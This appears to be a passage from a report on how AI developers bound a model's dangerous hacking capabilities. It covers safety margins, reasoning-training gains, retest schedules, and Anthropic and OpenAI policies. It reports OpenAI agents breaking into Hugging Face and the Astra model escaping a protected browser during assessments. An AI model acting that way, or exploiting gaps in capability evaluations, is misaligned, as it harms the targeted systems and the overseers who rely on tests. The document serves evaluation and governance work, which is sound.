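total CEG = C₁ × C₂^0.6 × C₃^0.36 × C₄^0.216 × C₅^0.13

Each exponent is 0.6 times the one before. By October 2023 the five totals were 169, 161, 45, 44 and 16, which the formula combines into about 45,000. Lifland and colleagues chose 0.6 by judgement. With 0.3 instead, the same totals give about 1,200, and with 0.8 they give about 2.4 million.

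The line they fitted through these totals over time rises about tenfold a year. Other constants that they considered defensible give anything from 4 to 40 times a year. They ask readers not to take the number too seriously, and list several reasons:

- They guessed many of the inputs.
- Nobody has defined the "average task", and researchers may prefer to publish results on tests where their method does unusually well.
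- Newer enhancements often use more computing, so part of the trend reflects higher spending. They expected this to cancel out roughly against enhancements they had missed.
- Gains on one model must eventually shrink. They thought it practically impossible for any enhancement to make GPT-2 as good at competitive programming as GPT-4.

They also came to doubt CEG as a measure. A high CEG may only mean that extra training compute does little to improve the skill being tested. CEG could even be infinite on a test where larger models do worse. They recommend running experiments that apply many enhancements to one fixed model, and forecasting raw scores instead of CEG.

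M shows why that last recommendation matters. If each model in M's family used ten times the training compute of the one before, their scores of 13%, 19%, 25% and 31% would mean that each tenfold increase adds 6 points. At the forecast rate, new methods would then add only 6 points a year. A 19-point gain would need a CEG of about 1,500, or more than three years of progress.

This comfortable-looking margin assumes that new methods help on the same tasks as more compute. In the 2023 study, a simple fitted curve put the CEG of fine-tuning on scientific papers at 1,700 on one hard mathematics test. Davidson and colleagues thought some of these fitted values were implausibly high. But the model's score did rise, and a single enhancement that improved hacking as much could use up M's margin.

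### Estimates that mix old weights with new models

Later estimates of progress are often higher, but most compare new models with old ones. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* estimates how quickly the training compute needed for a given level of ability falls, using subjective weightings to combine its data. Its 60-fold figure includes better architectures and better pre-training data. An attacker can't simply add these to existing weights, so a developer who used 60 as M's yearly gain would count many improvements that don't apply to M.

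In a newsletter post on the same subject, Epoch AI gives a best guess of about tenfold a year for all progress in training, with an 80% interval of 2- to 50-fold. This estimate too is mostly about new models. The post concludes that there is too little public data on post-training compute to estimate a trend for post-training alone. The only yearly figure Epoch found came from Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, which gave threefold as an "informal estimate" without reasoning.

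An Epoch AI article from August 2025, *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models*, comes closer to a result for fixed weights. It compares ordinary models with versions trained to reason at length before answering. For OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1, it finds a CEG of about 9 on graduate-level science questions. Across several pairs and tests, its central estimate is about 10, with a range of 1 to 100. The reasoning training probably added less than 20% to training compute. In the Claude models the article examined, roughly half the gain came from this training and half from letting the model think for longer.

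These numbers are also uncertain because Epoch AI had to guess which models shared the same starting weights. For example, it treated Claude 3.7 Sonnet as Claude 3.5 Sonnet with reasoning training added. We have to look at developers who publish their starting weights to find a case where they are known.

### What reasoning training did to one base model

In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek published *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), which describes how it trained a reasoning model called R1-Zero. The starting point was DeepSeek-V3-Base, a model that had finished pre-training and had no further training. DeepSeek used reinforcement learning without any worked solutions. For each question, the model wrote a group of answers, and a program checked them. Each answer then received a value:

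A = (its reward − the group's average reward) / (the standard deviation of the group's rewards)

Training makes answers with a positive A more likely and the others less likely. If a right answer earns 1, a wrong one earns 0, and 2 of 16 answers are right, then A is about +2.6 for each right answer and about −0.4 for each wrong one. Over thousands of training steps, the model began to write longer solutions, check its own work and try other approaches when one failed.

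The test was AIME 2024, a difficult American mathematics exam for school students. R1-Zero's average score rose from 15.6% at the start of training to 71.0%, a gain of 55 points, according to the original paper. The revised version gives 77.9%, a gain of 62 points. When the model answered each question 64 times and submitted its most common answer, it scored 86.7%.

A developer trying to allow for this a year or so earlier, in March 2024, would have had two sources of evidence. One was METR's scaffolding experiment, in which the best scaffold added 8 points to GPT-4's score and OpenAI's post-training had added 26 (25 if we subtract the rounded scores). The other was the forecast by Lifland and colleagues. To convert their CEG into points, the table uses the slope from one of their examples, a question-answering test on which GPT-4 scored 15 points more than GPT-3.5 with about ten times the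 compute.

| Basis for the margin | Points added to 15.6% | Resulting limit |
|---|---|---|
| METR's best scaffold | 8 | 24% |
| Forecast of 10 times a year | 15 | 31% |
| Fastest forecast, 40 times a year | 24 | 40% |
| OpenAI's post-training of GPT-4 | 26 | 42% |
| R1-Zero's actual score | 55 to 62 | 71% to 78% |

None of these margins is nearly large enough. The fastest forecast would have covered even the lower score only if a tenfold increase in training compute had added 35 points on the exam.

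In CEG terms, by contrast, reasoning training looks ordinary, because Epoch AI's central estimate of 10 matches what Lifland and colleagues forecast for a single year. The difference arises partly because GPT-4o had already been through post-training, which left less to gain. But it also shows that a margin stated as a multiple of compute can seem to hold while scores rise far beyond it.

A margin of 62 points would have been enough, but it would be useless. M's threshold is 60%, so with that margin even a model that solved nothing would fail.

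### How far the case carries over

The 15.6% came from a base model with little elicitation. A tester who had fine-tuned it on good solutions, as M's testers did with M, would probably have started from a higher score and needed a smaller margin. Some of the ability was also latent in the base model. DeepSeek reports that the pre-training data contained many examples of mathematical and programming work, including some answers from OpenAI's models that other people had posted online. It concludes that such base models have "substantial potential for complex reasoning tasks".

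This method was already available to DeepSeek's own testers. Epoch AI notes that the company had trained the finished version of V3 partly on the output of an earlier R1 model. A developer that knows of an unpublished technique can test with it instead of adding a margin for it.

Researchers have trained another set of weights, the base model Qwen2.5-32B, in several ways and tested each resulting model on the same exam. The results show how much the details of training can matter.

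| Training applied to Qwen2.5-32B | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|
| A plain version of DeepSeek's method | 30% |
| DeepSeek's own reinforcement learning | 47% |
| DAPO, an improved open method | 50% |
| Imitating solutions written by DeepSeek's R1 | 73% |

The first and third results come from *DAPO* (2025), published two months after DeepSeek's paper, and the other two come from DeepSeek. The difference between 47% and 50% means little because the exam has only 30 questions, but DAPO reached 50% with half as many training steps. The 20-point gap between the plain version and DAPO is harder to dismiss. It came from several small changes, such as filtering out overlong answers, which added 6 points, and skipping questions that teach the model nothing because all the answers in the group score the same.

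A tester who had tried only the plain version could honestly have reported that reinforcement learning takes these weights to 30%. M's 24% after fine-tuning might be an underestimate for the same reason. So the margin often has to cover mistakes in today's recipe as well as new inventions.

The 73% should be read differently because much of that ability came from R1. An attacker who can download R1, which scored 80%, gains nothing on this exam from the Qwen version. But if a stronger model's hacking solutions were public, an attacker could use the same approach to teach M hacking. Whoever makes the claim about M should specify whether it covers training on such solutions.

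The gain was much smaller in other fields. DeepSeek found no great improvement in software engineering, where it had done little reinforcement learning because each attempt takes so long to test. Epoch AI found essentially no gain from reasoning on about a tenth of the tests it examined. The method works best when a program can check answers quickly and reliably. Many hacking tasks allow that, so M's developer can't dismiss the mathematics result. However, a recent model like M would normally have had reasoning training already and can't gain from it a second time, so the margin has to cover methods that come later.

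### Past gains, forecasts and old weights

A developer could set the margin by adding the typical or the largest past gain on similar tasks. Outsiders can check this easily, but the choice between the two largely decides the outcome. In the 2023 survey, the typical CEG was 5 to 30, while the largest in mathematics was over 2,000. Past gains also come only from methods already invented and tested, mostly on ordinary tasks.

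Expert forecasts can draw on research that has not yet produced results. The developer can also ask experts directly for the estimate it needs, such as the chance that someone within the budget gets M to 60% before the claim expires. This avoids relying on CEG and the average task. But experts can know about a technique and still misjudge it. Lifland and colleagues listed a method related to reasoning training, in which a model writes programming puzzles and solutions, a program checks them, and the model trains on the correct ones. They gave it no weight in their total because they thought existing methods were better for anyone willing to spend the effort and compute. Ten months later, DeepSeek published R1-Zero, which also learned from automatic checks of its own answers.

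The developer can also take weights that it tested a year or more ago and re-test them with current methods, within the original budget. The difference between the two scores is the margin the developer should have added at the time. Lifland and colleagues asked for this fixed-model experiment, which measures the gain in points on the dangerous tasks themselves.

Suppose the model in M's family that scores 25% today scored 15% when testers measured it a year ago. A year of new methods then added 10 points. Adding 10 to M's 41% gives 51%, which is under the threshold. However, Davidson and colleagues warn that many enhancements begin to work only when a model is large enough. M is larger than the older model, so it might gain more from the same methods.

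Few developers have a reason to collect this evidence. Aaron Scher, a researcher at MIRI, points out that companies replace their models so quickly that it makes little sense to keep improving an old one. He thinks the last language models that people fully elicited were probably the BERT family, released in 2018, which thousands of researchers studied for years. As a result, he argues, nobody can put a confident upper bound on what today's models could do after several more years of work.

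OpenAI may have better data than most. Scher quotes its co-founder Greg Brockman as saying that the company's models from GPT-4o in April 2024 to December 2025 were all built on the same pre-trained model. If so, the company could measure about 20 months of gains from one starting point. Those gains would probably overestimate what an attacker like M's, with only $1 million to spend on computing, could achieve.

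Re-testing gives the most relevant evidence of the three, but it too would have missed reasoning training if the developer had done it before the method existed. It works best as a check on the other two. If a developer's usual margin would have been too small for two of its last five models, the developer should stop using that margin, even if the forecast behind it seemed reasonable. Experts can then judge whether anything now in development looks likely to bring larger gains than those of the past few years.

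### Two margins for M

Suppose M's developer has no old weights to test and uses the two METR figures. Adding 8 points to the 41% limit gives 49%, under the 60% threshold, but adding 26 gives 67%, over it. The 8- and 26-point figures come from METR's tests of GPT-4 on a different set of tasks, which included almost no hacking. They are used here only for illustration and can't establish how much new methods will add to M.

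Neither figure is a natural margin for M. The 8 points were within the range of chance and came from one scaffold, while the claim about M has to allow for every method published before the claim expires. The 26 points measure the difference between a raw model and a finished one, and M has already had that kind of training. A developer could fairly argue that 26 is therefore too high, but R1-Zero's result shows that a new kind of training can add more than the old kind did.

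Adding points is also a crude way to apply one model's gain to another, since an 8-point gain may be harder or easier to achieve at 41% than at 5%. An alternative is to multiply the odds of success. METR's scaffold raised GPT-4 from 30% to 38%, which multiplied the odds by 1.4. Applied to M, the same multiplier raises 41% to about 50%, close to the 49% from adding points. OpenAI's post-training raised the score from 5% to 30%, which multiplied the odds by about 8. That multiplier would take M to 85%, compared with 66% from adding points. The larger margin therefore depends heavily on the method of calculation, apart from the question of whether it suits M.

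A developer should decide how to set the margin before the tests, along with the attacker and the budget, because once it has seen M's 41% it will be tempted to choose the margin of 8. It can also bring the expiry date forward and test the unchanged weights again before renewing the claim, so that the margin covers fewer months of new methods. If M's weights are already public, though, an earlier expiry date only shortens the developer's claim, because attackers can keep using the weights after that date.

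## When to test unchanged weights again

A capability claim about M can become false even if M's weights don't change. The claim covers what an attacker could do with M by a certain date, and that changes as other people improve methods and tools and lower prices. Developers therefore need re-evaluation triggers, which are dates or events after which they must test a capability claim again.

### What can overturn an old result

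The table lists seven changes that can undermine M's result even though its weights stay the same. For each change, it gives a signal that would reveal it and the part of the work the developer should repeat.

| Change | Signal | What to repeat |
|---|---|---|
| Better methods | A paper or program that raises the scores of similar models | Fine-tuning or the search for scaffolds, using the new method |
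| New tools | The release of, say, a program for finding software flaws that a model can operate | The held-out tasks, with the tool in M's scaffold |
| Cheaper inference | A fall in the price of running models | Any runs that the attacker's budget would once have cut short |
| New information about threats | A report of an attack by a route or a group that the claim leaves out | The choice of tasks and attacker, then the tests that depend on it |
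| Leaked weights | Signs of a theft, or a copy of M online | The safety margin, because the developer can no longer withdraw M |
| An incident | Someone uses M for an attack that it failed to carry out in tests | That attack, and all the elicitation if M succeeds |
| A flaw in the first test | A review of transcripts, or a higher score from another team | The affected runs, and every choice that depended on them |

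Not every signal requires a full test. M's score levelled off at 10 million tokens per task in runs of up to 40 million, so cheaper inference alone would probably raise it little. Cheaper training could matter more, because the attacker's $1 million would buy more training. A new scaffold might also make better use of long runs, so the testers would have to check again where the score levels off.

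Unlike the other six, a flaw in the first test means the result was never sound. In October 2024, Anthropic reviewed the first year of its policy and found that some of its tests had lacked basic elicitation, such as asking the model to reason step by step or taking the best of several answers (Anthropic, 2026). It considered the risk of a serious underestimate low, but the review includes no new scores to support this. A developer that finds such a gap should repeat the affected tests at once, whatever its schedule.

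Testers who repeat the evaluation should first rerun the old set-up. If M no longer scores about 31% in its old scaffold, something in the test environment has changed, and they can't attribute a different score to the new method. They should also check whether anyone has published solutions to the held-out tasks, since M could now find these through a browser or learn them in fine-tuning.

### Dates, events and scores

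A calendar trigger requires a new test after a fixed time. An event trigger requires one after something happens, such as a theft or the publication of a new training method. With a performance trigger, testers run a quick check from time to time and start a full test if the score passes a set level.

The main advantage of a calendar trigger is that it doesn't rely on anyone noticing progress. Ten small improvements to scaffolds might together add 12 points to M's score even though none of them would justify a new test by itself. The disadvantage is that progress is uneven, so a large improvement may come between scheduled tests.

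Event triggers can prompt a new test sooner, but someone has to notice the event and recognise that it matters. Researchers constantly publish new methods, and the company that decides which of them matter would also pay for the test. It can limit its discretion by listing the events in advance. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* has a similar provision. When OpenAI accepts a model's risks, it documents its reasons and the foreseeable conditions under which they might no longer hold. M's list could include any public method that adds ten points to a similar model's score on hacking tasks.

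Performance triggers depend less on judgement, but small checks are noisy. Suppose M's testers try the newest public methods every month on the 50 tasks they set aside during fine-tuning. M always solves 10 of these, never solves 29, and solves each of the other 11 half the time. Two runs with the same set-up would then differ by 10 points or more about one time in 20. The testers could easily detect a jump of 20 points in a month, but not a rise of 2. Monthly checks are therefore useful for catching sudden advances, but a full test on a fixed date is better for catching slow ones.

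OpenAI's experience with Astra shows how quickly test results and events can change a company's judgement. On 7 August, *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) reported that a few days of internal test results, together with expert assessments, had led the company to conclude the night before that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities. Eleven days later, *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) gave a second reason for strengthening the company's safeguards: its own agents had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Astra was a new model that OpenAI was already testing, whereas old weights will produce new test results only if someone has arranged to keep testing them.

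### Timing rules in company policies

Anthropic has changed its timing rules several times. OpenAI has two sets, one in its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) and one in the governance framework it wrote partly to comply with the EU's code of practice.

| Rule | Regular timing | What brings action forward | Models already released |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, version 2.2 (May 2025) | A new assessment after six months of accumulated elicitation methods | A fourfold rise in effective compute, or a decision by the officer in charge of the policy | Covered "as needed" |
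| Anthropic, version 3.1 (April 2026) | A risk report every three to six months | A much more capable release, or a riskier internal model | All covered in the report |
| Anthropic, version 3.4 (July 2026) | The same, with a cut-off date up to 30 days before publication | Much the same | All covered as of the cut-off date |
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework | Reassessment of its evaluations "as needed" | A new deployment, or a major change to an old one | Covered if the deployment changes |
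| OpenAI, governance framework | A decision every six months on whether to update the model's report | Good reason to think that the case for accepting its risks no longer holds | The most capable models, with exceptions |

Under version 2.2, Anthropic first checked whether a model was "notably more capable" than the last one it had fully assessed. A model qualified if it met either condition in the table. Effective compute uses the same scale as compute-equivalent gain, but counts larger training runs as well as better algorithms. Anthropic planned to track it during pre-training, so the effective-compute condition would mostly apply to new models. Unchanged weights would become due for testing under the six-month condition.

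Anthropic measured those six months by the calendar because it had no metric for how much the new methods added. A six-month period therefore counted the same whether someone invented reasoning training during it or little happened. The company said it was still researching a better measure.

The rule also linked the interval between tests to the margin. Anthropic made informal forecasts of how far further training and elicitation would raise test results before the next full round, so the margin had to last only until then. The model had to be unlikely to reach a threshold "absent surprising advances in widely accessible post-training enhancements". That exception is a reasonable limit on what a company can promise, but it leaves out the advances that a fixed schedule is worst at catching.

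Anthropic's first policy set the interval between tests at three months. The company finished its last round under that rule three days late because its teams were still improving their elicitation. It then extended the interval to six months, saying the shorter one had forced teams to prioritize frequent tests over thorough ones and better methods. If new methods add two points a month to M's score, testing every three months instead of every six reduces the possible increase between tests from 12 points to 6. But if haste causes testers to miss more than 6 points, the shorter interval leads to a larger possible underestimate of M's score.

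The first version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, from May 2024, had a similar rule. The company aimed to test its models after every sixfold rise in effective compute and after every three months of fine-tuning progress.

The 2026 versions of Anthropic's policy set a schedule for reports instead of assessments. Each report has to document capability evaluations for every model it covers, including all released models, but the policy doesn't require these results to be new. The conditions for an earlier update apply only to newly released or internal models. If someone found a much better way to elicit hacking skills from a two-year-old Claude model, Anthropic would not have to publish anything about it before the next regular report. With the 30-day allowance, the information in the previous report could be about seven months old by then. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* praises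 the reports for adding transparency but notes that they still rely largely on self-reporting.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework treats any one-time elicitation as a lower bound on what may emerge later, because scaffolds and other methods keep improving. That is a good reason to test old models again. Yet for a released model whose deployment stays the same, the framework calls only for monitoring new techniques and reassessing "as needed". If OpenAI changes the deployment, such as by letting customers fine-tune the model or by publishing its weights, the framework requires a new review when the old report no longer fits.

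The governance framework does set a date, but it lists three cases in which OpenAI would consider an update unnecessary:

- The model's capabilities have not materially changed since the last update.
- OpenAI plans to release a more capable model in less than a month.
- The model counts as similarly safe or safer under an appendix to the EU code.

The first exception depends on what "capabilities" means. If it means what the weights do in the same set-up as before, the exception always applies to unchanged weights, and OpenAI would never have to update the report. If it means what someone could now get the weights to do, OpenAI can't know whether the exception applies without testing again. Only the second meaning is useful for a claim about the weights. The framework mentions lighter tests at "appropriate trigger points", which could settle the question with less work, but it says only that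 OpenAI may run them.

The exception for an upcoming release makes sense for a product that the new model will replace, but not for copies of the old weights that other people have.

### Fixed periods and secure weights

Regular testing can support a claim about a changing world, provided that the weights are secure. In the Redwood Research post, Clymer suggests treating such a world as a series of fixed periods. Spelled out, the argument has four steps:

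1. The developer describes a stationary deployment that is at least as dangerous as present conditions. For M, the description would include every public training method and scaffold, plus an allowance for those likely to appear soon.
2. Testers elicit the model's capabilities under those conditions. The result holds for as long as real conditions are no worse.
3. The developer watches for new methods. Before real conditions become worse than the description, it writes a new description and runs the tests again.
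4. If the new result is too high, the developer acts before anyone can exploit it, by adding safeguards, limiting access or switching the model off.

The attraction is that nobody has to predict several years of research. Each test has to cover only the time until the next one.

The argument has two weak points even when the weights are secure. First, the allowance in the first step is a short-term forecast, which can still be wrong. Second, the last step takes time, and new methods keep appearing in the meantime. Testers may need a month to run the tests, and the developer may need another to build safeguards or move customers to a different model.

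### M on a six-month schedule

Suppose new methods raise M's 41% limit by two points a month. The limit then reaches the 60% threshold after nine and a half months. If the developer tests again after six months, the limit is 53%. If testing and responding take two months, the limit is 57% by the time the developer has acted. That is still 3 points below the threshold, so the schedule works.

More generally, the longest safe interval in months is

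(threshold − limit) / (points added per month) − (months needed to test and respond)

The answer depends heavily on the rate of improvement, which the developer doesn't know.

| Points added per month | Months until M's limit reaches 60% | Longest safe interval |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 19 | 17 months |
| 2 | 9.5 | 7.5 months |
| 3 | 6.3 | 4.3 months |
| 4 | 4.8 | 2.8 months |

If the limit rises three percentage points a month, the six-month schedule is already too slow, because the limit would reach 59% when the test began and 65% by the time the developer had responded.

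Even at two points a month, the developer can't wait another six months after the first retest. M's limit is then 53%, which is 7 points below the threshold, and six more months would take it to 65%. It would reach the threshold in three and a half months. Testing and responding take two months, so the next test has to begin in about six weeks. The intervals have to get shorter as the limit approaches the threshold, until there is no time for a proper test. After the 53% result, the developer should therefore start preparing the safeguards that M will need above the threshold.

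The calculation also affects the claim's expiry date. If the testers finish on 1 January 2027 and M's limit rises two points a month, it reaches 60% in mid-October, before the claim expires on 31 December. A developer that expects this rise can't honestly make the claim without choosing an earlier expiry date, such as 30 June.

All of this assumes steady progress. Suppose that two months after the first test, when M's limit is 45%, a research group publishes a training method that adds 20 points to M's score on hacking tasks, raising the limit to 65%. The next scheduled test is four months away and takes a month, so M stays above its threshold for five months before the developer finds out. A 20-point jump is not extreme, since reasoning training added at least 55 points to one model's score on a mathematics exam.

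Testing more often shortens the wait between such an advance and the next scheduled test, but only in proportion. If the advance is equally likely to come at any time, the average wait is three months on a six-month schedule and six weeks on a three-month one. An event trigger would remove the wait, leaving only the month that the test takes. If M is still on the developer's servers, the developer could also restrict access before testing.

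A rule to retest after an event fails if nobody recognises the event. Forecasters in 2024, for example, gave no weight to a forerunner of reasoning training. The rule also fails if attackers discover a new elicitation method and keep it secret. The developer can cover that case only with its safety margin.

### When the weights are public

Clymer limits the fixed-periods argument to AI software that remains secure on the developer's servers, because the last step requires the developer to act on a bad result. Suppose the developer has published M, and a test six months later puts its limit at 62%. The developer can warn software makers and governments, and can use M to look for the flaws that attackers would find with it. These measures may prevent some attacks, but the developer can't recall the copies or add a filter to them.

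The test before publication is therefore the last one that can keep M out of attackers' hands. Its margin has to last as long as M would be useful to an attacker, whereas a secure model's margin has to last only until the developer has acted on the next test. At two points a month, M's 19-point margin covers nine and a half months, but the downloaded files will last much longer. OpenAI requires a review before it publishes an existing model's weights, which is the right time for one, but this review has to look much further ahead than a review for an API.

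A developer might reply that open models soon become obsolete. If a stronger one appears within nine months, attackers will probably switch to it, and M will add little to what they can do. This is plausible, but it is an argument about M's marginal risk, not its capabilities. The developer also can't control when the stronger model appears or whether it is better at hacking.

Theft has the same effect as publication, except that the developer may not know about it. In version 2.2, Anthropic left some room for the possibility of someone stealing a model in the months after testing and building on it, but admitted that such effects were very hard to estimate. That allowance is too short if a thief keeps the files for years. A developer that relies on regular tests therefore needs good evidence that its weights are secure and a way to detect theft. If it discovers a theft, it should recalculate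 the margin as if it had published the model.

Testing published weights again is still worthwhile because the warning gives defenders time to prepare and the result helps the developer decide whether to publish later models. If the limit were 62% after six months, new methods would have added 21 points. The developer would learn this too late to withhold M's weights, but it would know that a 19-point margin is too small for the next model it wants to publish.

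## Deciding under doubt, and what excess caution costs

M's developer can run every test well and still not know whether M is below its threshold. A margin of 8 points would put M's limit at 49% and a margin of 26 points would put it at 67%, but the evidence doesn't show which margin is right. The developer has to decide anyway whether to add safeguards or withhold the weights.

The usual rule for such cases puts the burden of proof on the developer. A developer that can't show a model is below a threshold must treat it as above. A model can therefore get the stronger safeguards either because testers found the dangerous ability or because they couldn't rule it out.

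### Anthropic's version of the rule

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) required the company to make a compelling case that it had covered the most likely and most serious routes to harm. Its tests had to provide strong evidence that the model lacked the skills needed to cause such harm, even when researchers had enough resources to stand in for realistic attackers. The chief executive and the officer in charge of the policy then decided whether the case was good enough.

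If it wasn't, Anthropic would apply stronger safeguards, called AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), and check whether the model needed the next level up. If it couldn't apply the safeguards immediately, it would use interim measures. As a last resort, which it thought unlikely, it would withdraw the model or delete the weights.

A footnote predicted that there might be "a substantial period" in which models were not demonstrably close to a threshold but Anthropic still couldn't rule out the risk. This happened in biology. Anthropic activated ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025, and in February 2026 it still described the evidence as ambiguous. Its models passed most of the tests it could run quickly, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but those results didn't show that the risk was high either.

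### OpenAI's precautionary ratings

OpenAI has applied the same rule several times. In July 2025, it treated ChatGPT agent, a version of ChatGPT that can browse and run commands, as High in biology and chemistry, although it had no "definitive evidence" that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe harm. It treated gpt-5-thinking the same way, also without such evidence. In February 2026, it extended the rule to cybersecurity, treating GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model, as High because it could not rule out that the model had reached that level. It had rated the previous version, GPT-5.2-Codex, as very capable in cybersecurity but below High.

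| Date | Model | Field | OpenAI's conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | ChatGPT agent | Biology and chemistry | Treated as High, without definitive evidence |
| August 2025 | gpt-5-thinking | Biology and chemistry | Treated as High, without definitive evidence |
| February 2026 | GPT-5.3-Codex | Cyber | Treated as High, because OpenAI couldn't rule it out |
| 7 August 2026 | Astra | Cyber | Critical not ruled out |
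| 1 September 2026 | Astra | Cyber | Critical |

An OpenAI researcher quoted by Fortune (2025) said that releasing ChatGPT agent without such protections would have been "deeply irresponsible", even though he couldn't say for sure that the model was dangerous. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological risks, praised the decision in *Risky Business* as the kind of precaution that emerging technologies need.

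The Astra case is the most informative because OpenAI soon resolved the doubt. A model reaches Critical in cyber, the level above High, if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected real-world systems without human help. It also does so if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets when given only a general goal. When OpenAI announced on 7 August that it couldn't rule out that Astra had reached Critical, it paused internal work on the model that did not yet meet stricter security requirements. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that OpenAI would also slow Astra's development until the right safeguards were in place.

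OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes what changed the rating from "cannot rule out" to "meets". Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known flaws into working attacks. Some of those flaws might have been in its training data, so OpenAI built a second test from 20 flaws that had become public more recently. Astra did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol on this test, and also used two previously unknown flaws. In expert-led assessments, it broke out of a well-protected browser and gained full control of an operating system from an ordinary account. One browser and one operating system are fewer than the "many" systems in the first part of the definition, so the rating probably still involved some judgement.

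After 25 days of doubt about Astra, OpenAI concluded that the model was dangerous. This is only one case, but it supports acting before the evidence is complete.

### What Anthropic changed in version 3

The third version of Anthropic's policy, published in February 2026, dropped the implied promise to pause whenever the company couldn't keep risks acceptable. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026) separates what the company plans to do regardless of what its competitors do from what it recommends to the whole industry. It keeps protections at least as strong as ASL-3 for models that could help people with basic technical training make known kinds of chemical or biological weapons.

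The burden of proof remains mainly in the recommendations, which say a developer should provide "a strong argument" that its models won't make catastrophes significantly more likely. If Anthropic lacks such an argument, it commits to delaying its own work only in certain cases, such as when it has a clear lead in building a highly capable model. It says it would strongly consider pausing in other cases too.

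For automated AI research, doubt counted as passing the threshold under version 2.2, but doubt alone no longer seems to be enough. Read literally, under version 3.1 the threshold is met only if Anthropic determines that its models could replace all its research staff at competitive cost, or that AI is dramatically speeding up progress.

Anthropic gives three reasons for the rewrite:

- The thresholds turned out to be far more ambiguous than it had expected. It could protect its own models while in doubt, but "we can't rule it out" was a weak argument for persuading other companies and governments to act.
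- Governments had moved slowly on AI safety, and policy had shifted towards competitiveness and growth.
- One company might be unable to meet the requirements at higher levels by itself. The RAND Corporation has described security against the most capable state institutions as "currently not possible".

The policy adds that if careful developers pause and others don't, the developers with the weakest protections will set the pace. GovAI, a research centre on AI governance, reports another justification. Anthropic had an incentive not to declare that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds, because doing so could have forced very costly safeguards or a pause.

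These arguments are stronger against an automatic pause than against taking precautions under doubt. Anthropic says it could apply the ASL-3 safeguards on its own and at reasonable cost. The rule worked when the precautions were manageable, but came under strain when they might have meant stopping work.

GovAI's reviewers at first worried that dropping the promise made Anthropic more likely to deploy a model with unacceptable risks. They became more positive after a closer look, partly because the old promise had always allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if a competitor passed the same threshold without equivalent ones. The reviewers concluded that being honest about constraints is better than keeping a commitment the company wouldn't follow in practice.

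### How likely does the danger have to be?

No test of a language model can bring the chance that it has a capability down to zero, so "cannot rule out" must mean more than a chance above zero. A developer needs to know how much doubt is enough to justify acting, and that depends on how much harm would come from acting needlessly and how much from failing to act when the model does have the capability.

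Let p be the probability that the model is dangerous. If the developer adds safeguards to a harmless model, the cost is F, the cost of a false alarm. If it leaves a dangerous model without them, the cost is M, the cost of a miss. (In the formulas here, M is this cost and not the model.) The expected cost of acting is (1 − p) × F, and the expected cost of not acting is p × M. Acting is cheaper when

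p > F / (F + M)

| A miss costs | Act when the probability of danger exceeds |
|---|---|
| 10 times as much as a false alarm | 9% |
| 50 times as much | 2% |
| 1,000 times as much | 0.1% |

In the earlier example, the chance that an attacker could reach 60% fell from 20% to 2.4% after thorough testing. That remaining chance is still just enough to justify safeguards if a miss is 50 times as bad as a false alarm, but not if it is only ten times as bad.

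Nobody knows these costs precisely, so the rule is most useful for checking whether the decision changes across a plausible range of costs. At a probability of 15%, the developer should act under every row of the table, so it doesn't need a more precise ratio. At 2.4%, the decision depends on the ratio, so the developer needs either a better estimate of the costs or a better test.

The formula also doesn't specify who is harmed by each kind of error. The developer bears much of the harm from a false alarm, while most of the harm from a miss falls on other people. A developer that counted only a fifth of the harm to others would use a ratio of 10 instead of 50, and wouldn't act until the probability reached 9%. This is a good reason to set the rule before the test results come in, and to let someone outside the company help set it.

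The rule assumes that the safeguards prevent all of the harm. If they prevent only a share r of it, the developer should act when

p > F / (F + r × M)

If a miss is 50 times as bad as a false alarm, safeguards that prevent half the harm are worth adding when the probability that the model has the dangerous capability is above 3.8%. Safeguards that prevent a tenth of the harm are worth adding only when it is above 17%. A developer whose safeguards are that weak should look for better ones before concluding that doing nothing is reasonable.

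### How cautious steps pile up

To set an upper limit on M's score, the developer has to estimate the effects of task choice, leftover refusals, missed gains from fine-tuning and scaffolds, and methods not yet invented. A cautious team might take a high estimate for each and add them up. Each estimate looks reasonable, but the total can include far more caution than anyone intended.

Suppose there are five errors, all independent and normally distributed around zero with the same standard deviation, σ. The 95th percentile of one error is 1.645σ, so adding five of these gives 8.2σ. But the errors partly cancel out, because all five are unlikely to be large at once. The standard deviation of their sum is √5 × σ, or about 2.24σ, and

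8.2σ / 2.24σ ≈ 3.7

A value 3.7 standard deviations above the mean is at about the 99.99th percentile. The team meant to accept a 5% chance of being wrong but has accepted only about a 1 in 8,500 chance. Under the decision rule, that makes sense only if a miss is about 8,500 times as bad as a false alarm.

If σ is 4 points for M, adding the five separate allowances to 31% gives 64%, above the 60% threshold. Adding the 95th percentile of the combined error instead gives 46%, well below it. The developer would treat M as dangerous under the first method but not the second, with the same evidence and the same opinion about each step.

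The obvious correction is to combine the uncertainties first, then add a single margin based on how harmful each kind of error is. If a miss is 50 times as harmful as a false alarm, the margin would be at about the 98th percentile of the combined error.

However, elicitation errors may not be independent. A team that is bad at fine-tuning may also be bad at scaffolds, and a single new training method could make several allowances too small at once. If each pair of errors has a correlation of 0.5, the same total is only at about the 98th percentile. If the errors are perfectly correlated, it is at exactly the 95th, and the caution hasn't accumulated. Missed abilities also only lower a score, so those errors aren't centred on zero. A developer that removes the extra caution therefore has to explain why it thinks the errors are independent.

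Anthropic's first policy had a fixed margin of this kind, a sixfold buffer. The company removed it in October 2024 because evaluation science was not mature enough to determine the right size. It also decided that an early threshold for autonomous replication (a model's ability to copy and sustain itself) had been too strict, since abilities at that level would not require ASL-3 safeguards. It turned that threshold into a checkpoint that prompts more tests.

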